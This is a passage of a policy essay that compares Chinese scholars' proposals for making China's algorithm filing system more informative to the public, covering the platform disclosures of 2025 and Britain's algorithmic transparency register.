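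Schaefer's more careful wording, that the records cover "most public-facing" generative tools, is easier to defend than "definitive". The claim is probably true of products from established companies, which need a filing number to get into some app stores. It is less certain for the small web tools and agents that regulators keep taking down.

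## How could filing be made to inform the public?

Most proposals for a more informative system come from Chinese legal scholars, who share Liu's complaint that companies decide how much to explain. Some would tell companies what to write. Others care more about whether anyone checks the explanations, or about what users can do when an explanation doesn't help them.

New legislation may not make filing more informative to the public. In March 2024 a group of scholars published a draft AI law. Its Article 53, which Liu quotes, would give providers of "critical" AI seven working days to file after officials told them that they counted as critical. Officials would then have thirty working days to accept the filing or ask for more documents. The article does not require anyone to publish anything. Pi and colleagues describe two later official steps. Regulators added the 2025 requirements for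 labelling AI-generated content to the filing procedures, and a draft of December 2025 on humanlike chatbots repeated the duty to register. As they describe them, both steps expand what companies must file without making more information public.

### What companies would have to explain

Wan and Peng (2024), in *以标准化实现算法透明研究*, want a standard form for disclosure. Their model is the British government's 2021 standard for public bodies, which consists of a list of required fields, a template and a guide to the process. A Chinese version would focus on an algorithm's purpose and how it works technically, and would not require source code. Companies would also have to assess an algorithm's likely effects before offering it to the public.

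A form with set questions would make the disclosure texts more consistent. If it included a question about when a person reviews the algorithm's decisions, for example, Aliyun Drive would have to tell users this, as Youku already does. Researchers could also compare thousands of answers to the same question, which is hard with free text.

Wan and Peng like standards because officials and industry can revise them faster than legislation. They also point out that Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba followed an international privacy standard for their cloud services instead of working directly from the EU's data protection law. Because such standards are usually voluntary, Wan and Peng suggest using a system in China's Standardisation Law under which companies publicly declare the standards they follow. Readers could learn from a declaration which questions a company had promised to answer, but not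 whether its answers were true.

Liu would have the regulator set the level of disclosure according to the danger of the product and the nature and expertise of the company. The regulator would order providers of high-risk generative AI to publish information. A separate list would exempt state secrets, trade secrets and private personal information. The list could work if it named specific items, such as the exact weights in a ranking formula, because companies could put almost anything into a general category of "trade secrets".

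A bigger problem is that Liu's plan would let a company use an algorithm it developed itself without filing or disclosing it, provided the algorithm is explainable. Elsewhere in the article, Liu suggests licensing hard-to-explain algorithms instead of filing them. Together, these changes would leave filing mainly for explainable algorithms that a company got from someone else. Weibo's trending formula, which is simple and presumably Weibo's own, could disappear from the public record.

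In *算法透明的困境及规制路径研究*, Cui and Xia (2024) propose a more workable way to vary disclosure, based on who controls the algorithm, what they use it for and who wants to know. Public authorities would disclose the most. Companies with a large market share would disclose more than small ones, which would only be encouraged to disclose. In medicine or criminal justice, officials could require a model that people can understand, even if it is less accurate.

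Ordinary users would get a plain-language explanation of an algorithm's purpose, risks, basic logic, main parameters and approximate weights, while regulators could see formulas and exact weights. Weibo, for example, would presumably have to tell users roughly how much searches, discussion and sharing each count towards a topic's trending rank, while the CAC would get the exact numbers.

### Who would check what companies write

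Officials can check a public explanation only against information they have, and algorithm filings may not give them much. An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论*, describes registering on the CAC's filing system in late 2022 and finding that the form labelled the fields for the model and its training data as optional. A company could therefore, at least at that time, complete an algorithm filing without naming any datasets. This supports Pekingnology's reading of the user manual over Sheehan and Du's.

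Cui and Xia want officials to review the substance of filings against technical standards, not just check that the documents are complete. Officials would also inspect models and order companies to refile if the models had changed. It isn't clear who would do this work. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify what companies already submit, and Cui and Xia write that direct, continuous supervision of algorithms is almost impossible. Cui and Xia would therefore have companies set up independent committees to review their own algorithms, and have officials supervise that process.

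Cui and Xia also want companies to be liable for false filings, misleading explanations, major omissions and padding, in which a company hides the useful facts among irrelevant material. They compare padding to a false statement under company and securities law. Consumers who suffered harm could claim compensation, and the worst cases would be crimes. Cui and Xia would be lenient with a company that hadn't noticed a change in its algorithm but updated its filing when told to.

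Liability only works if a company's statements are specific enough to be proved false. Aliyun Drive, for example, says it takes "different" measures for different grades of risk, which would be very hard to disprove. If companies faced penalties for errors but could still choose how much to write, their lawyers would probably advise them to write less. Cui and Xia's penalties therefore need to be combined with something like Wan and Peng's form.

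Liu's proposal relies more on the public. Before filing, a company would appear in a special section of the CAC's site and answer questions about consumer rights and privacy. After filing, users could report problems through the system they already use to look up algorithms. They could easily spot some errors, such as a Youku list of popular searches with forty entries instead of thirty, but would have little chance of noticing that a company had misdescribed how its model uses their age. Liu doesn't propose a deadline for the CAC to reply to complaints, or a requirement that it publish its findings.

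Another article, *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025), published by the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China (UESTC), is mainly about helping officials. Its abstract recommends that government bodies share filing information with one another and grade companies by their compliance record. A market regulator could then see what the CAC knows, but users would learn nothing new. The abstract also recommends spot checks of a kind common in China, in which agencies choose both the inspectors and the companies at random and publish the results. These could be more useful to the public than the information sharing, because people could read findings that didn't come from the companies.

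### Is more transparency worth having?

Before filing began, Shen Weiwei (2019) argued in *算法透明原则的迷思* that algorithmic transparency is often impossible and often unnecessary. Airports choose some passengers for extra screening, and a terrorist who knew the method could avoid being chosen. Google once published how its PageRank algorithm ordered search results, but low-quality websites used the information to climb the rankings, so Google became more secretive.

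Shen also argues that disclosure may explain very little. Most people can't read code, and a system that keeps learning may have changed by the time anyone examines it. The engineers who built AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, couldn't explain each of its moves. Disclosure doesn't reliably expose mistakes either. The Heartbleed security flaw went unnoticed for two years in software whose code anyone could read. A passenger who knows an airport's screening rule still can't tell whether staff followed it.

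Shen would rather hold companies responsible for the harm they cause. American courts eventually took this approach to piracy on file-sharing networks, asking whether a company had contributed to copyright infringement instead of how its software was built.

This is a strong case against publishing code. Shen defines transparency as the disclosure of source code, inputs and outputs, but none of the filing proposals goes that far. Shen also cites seven principles that the Association for Computing Machinery, an American professional body, issued in 2017, and counts most of them as accountability after the event. One of the seven is that organisations should test their models for discriminatory effects and publish the results. So even Shen's view leaves room for publishing test results.

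Holding companies accountable after harm also requires information. Wan and Peng describe a lawsuit against Alimama, Alibaba's advertising business, in which the court treated the logic behind a big-data analysis as a fact that needed proof. The judges wouldn't rely on the technical report alone. However, a court can obtain such information privately, so the case supports disclosure to judges more than disclosure to the public.

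An Jincheng replies to the sceptics that transparency is worth having for its own sake. People who know how a system judges them can adapt to it, make their own choices and trust it for good reasons, and companies behave better when they feel watched. An Jincheng's example is the food delivery company Meituan, which disclosed and improved its delivery-time algorithm to protect its reputation after the press reported that the algorithm was putting pressure on riders and endangering road safety. A legal case would have been difficult, so publicity worked where Shen's approach might have failed. But that publicity came from journalists, and Meituan disclosed the algorithm in response to it.

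An Jincheng proposes three levels of obligation:

- Companies would choose whether to use more transparent models or publish their code, but would have to give reasons if they didn't.
- Users could ask for an explanation of a decision, and companies would have to reply by a deadline. They could refuse to give technical details if they justified the refusal, and users could challenge it in court.
- Companies and government bodies would have to tell people when an algorithm makes a decision about them. Courts could cancel an official decision if the agency had kept this quiet, and companies could face product liability.

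Filing belongs to the middle level, where procedures are strict and content is flexible. Flexible content allows for differences between algorithms, but China's filing rules already give companies a lot of flexibility over content. It would help if the duty to give reasons also covered the disclosure texts. Aliyun Drive would then have to explain why it doesn't publish an error rate.

### What platforms published in 2025

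Chinese platforms have already disclosed more than their filings contain. *平台算法从“黑箱”走向透明* (2025), a report by the newspaper Securities Times, describes disclosures that Douyin, Meituan, the social media app Xiaohongshu and others began making in late 2024.

Douyin explained that it hardly uses labels for videos or users. Neural networks predict each user's response to each video directly. Many people had assumed that Douyin tagged a video as, say, "cooking" and showed it to users with a matching tag. A Douyin engineer also listed ways the company adds variety, such as limiting how often similar videos appear and supporting niche interests. The 2022 disclosure text already mentioned prediction and variety, so the main news was how little Douyin uses labels. The newspaper's account still doesn't give the share of unfamiliar videos in a typical feed.

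Securities Times calls this the first time Douyin had made its algorithm public, and dates it to mid-April, a few weeks after the March publication TechNode reported. But Douyin's disclosure text had been on the CAC's site since 2022. If a financial newspaper can overlook it, few ordinary users are likely to have read it.

Meituan announced eight measures, including protecting riders from fatigue and publishing how it assigns orders. It said it tries to give riders orders along the same route so that they can earn more while riding safely and delivering on time. It also promised to phase out fines for late deliveries by the end of 2025. Riders could check that promise against their own pay, whereas no one can check most disclosure texts in this way. Weibo added short explanatory labels to its trending list.

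Official pressure came first, when the CAC and three other agencies issued a notice on 12 November 2024 for a campaign against algorithm abuses, according to the lawyer Cai Ming in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*. The targets included repetitive recommendations, manipulated trending lists, exploitation of delivery workers and higher prices for selected customers. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced CAC special action of clear and bright governance* (2024) lists greater transparency among the campaign's aims. Xinhua's *Chinese authorities tackle algorithmic exploitation of delivery workers* (2024) reports that the authorities specifically told platforms to correct algorithms that might exploit delivery workers.

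Competition also contributed to Meituan's changes, so they weren't due to the campaign alone. A researcher at a government-linked institute told Securities Times that Meituan was partly responding to the online retailer JD.com, which had entered the food delivery market and was offering riders social insurance.

Officials checked the platforms, but not necessarily what the platforms told the public. Companies had until 31 December 2024 to examine themselves against an official checklist. The authorities were to verify the results in January and finish a deeper assessment by 14 February, according to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues* (2024). Douyin published its explanation after that deadline. Securities Times doesn't mention any independent check of the new explanations. It reports complaints that some platforms described improvements without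 giving their core rules, or declared their algorithms ethical with no outside evidence. A temporary campaign can evidently get companies to publish more while still letting them choose what to publish.

### Britain's register of government algorithms

The register for Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard shows how a standard form works in practice. The comparison is imperfect because the British standard covers public bodies, while China's system mainly covers companies. A government department has fewer commercial secrets to protect and no shareholders.

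The first tier of each record is a short overview for the general public, and the second explains in more detail how the tool works, what it is for and what effects it may have. During the pilot the government published only the first tier, but it now publishes both by default. People can search by organisation, function, region, stage of deployment and date, sign up for email updates, and send feedback. Pi and colleagues note that civil society groups have used the records to investigate government algorithms.

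The register was voluntary at first and listed fewer than ten tools in 2022. The government made it compulsory for central departments and some other public bodies in February 2024, and by 2025 it held about eighty records. However, nobody outside an organisation verifies its record, and organisations face no formal penalty for leaving a tool out. They also decide which changes are important enough to report.

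One record describes a tool that Hampshire and Thames Valley Police planned to use to grade the risk of further domestic abuse. It lists the data sources and 46 risk factors, so a reader can learn far more about the tool than about Weibo's trending list. When the police published the record in 2022, they promised to add an impact assessment before deployment. They had not added one by 2025, and Pi and colleagues had to learn from other sources that the project was on hold.

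The missing assessment may not have broken the promise, because the police had apparently not deployed the tool. The record also dates from the voluntary period. The clearer failure is that someone reading the record in 2025 couldn't have known the project had stalled. A House of Lords committee warned in 2022 that the register would need regular reviews and some penalty for missing or incomplete entries.

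China already has a deadline for reporting changes and fines for serious breaches. But the CAC's lists record so few changes that a deadline evidently doesn't guarantee up-to-date records either. The second tier would be the most useful part for China to copy. Companies already write security self-assessments for the CAC, and they could publish a version without the sensitive parts with little extra work.

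### Which problems would remain

| Proposal | Required content | Public access | Verification | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Depends on risk, with wide exemptions | New section on the filing site | Stricter official review before filing | Public reporting channel |
| Wan and Peng | Standard form | No change | Impact assessment, but no outside checker | None |
| Cui and Xia | Depends on the company, use and reader | No change | Official review and liability | Compensation for harm |
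| UESTC article | No change | Sharing between agencies only | Random inspections with published results | None |
| An Jincheng | Flexible, within strict procedures | No change | Impact assessments and audits | Right to ask for an explanation and go to court |

Wan and Peng's form would probably do the most good on its own, because inspectors and users need specific statements to check. Without verification, though, it could produce records like the British police one, which was detailed when new but misleading three years later. Cui and Xia's liability and the random inspections in the UESTC article would address this problem if the CAC had enough staff to enforce them. Liu's complaints channel would cost less, but users could report only the problems they could see.

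None of the five proposals would much help researchers who want to study the filings as a whole. The scholars write mostly about a user who wants to understand one algorithm, and the CAC's new search function serves that same user. Britain's register already lets people filter records by function and date. The CAC could offer the same filters and publish its lists as a single spreadsheet. Companies could hardly object that this would reveal their trade secrets, since the lists are already public.
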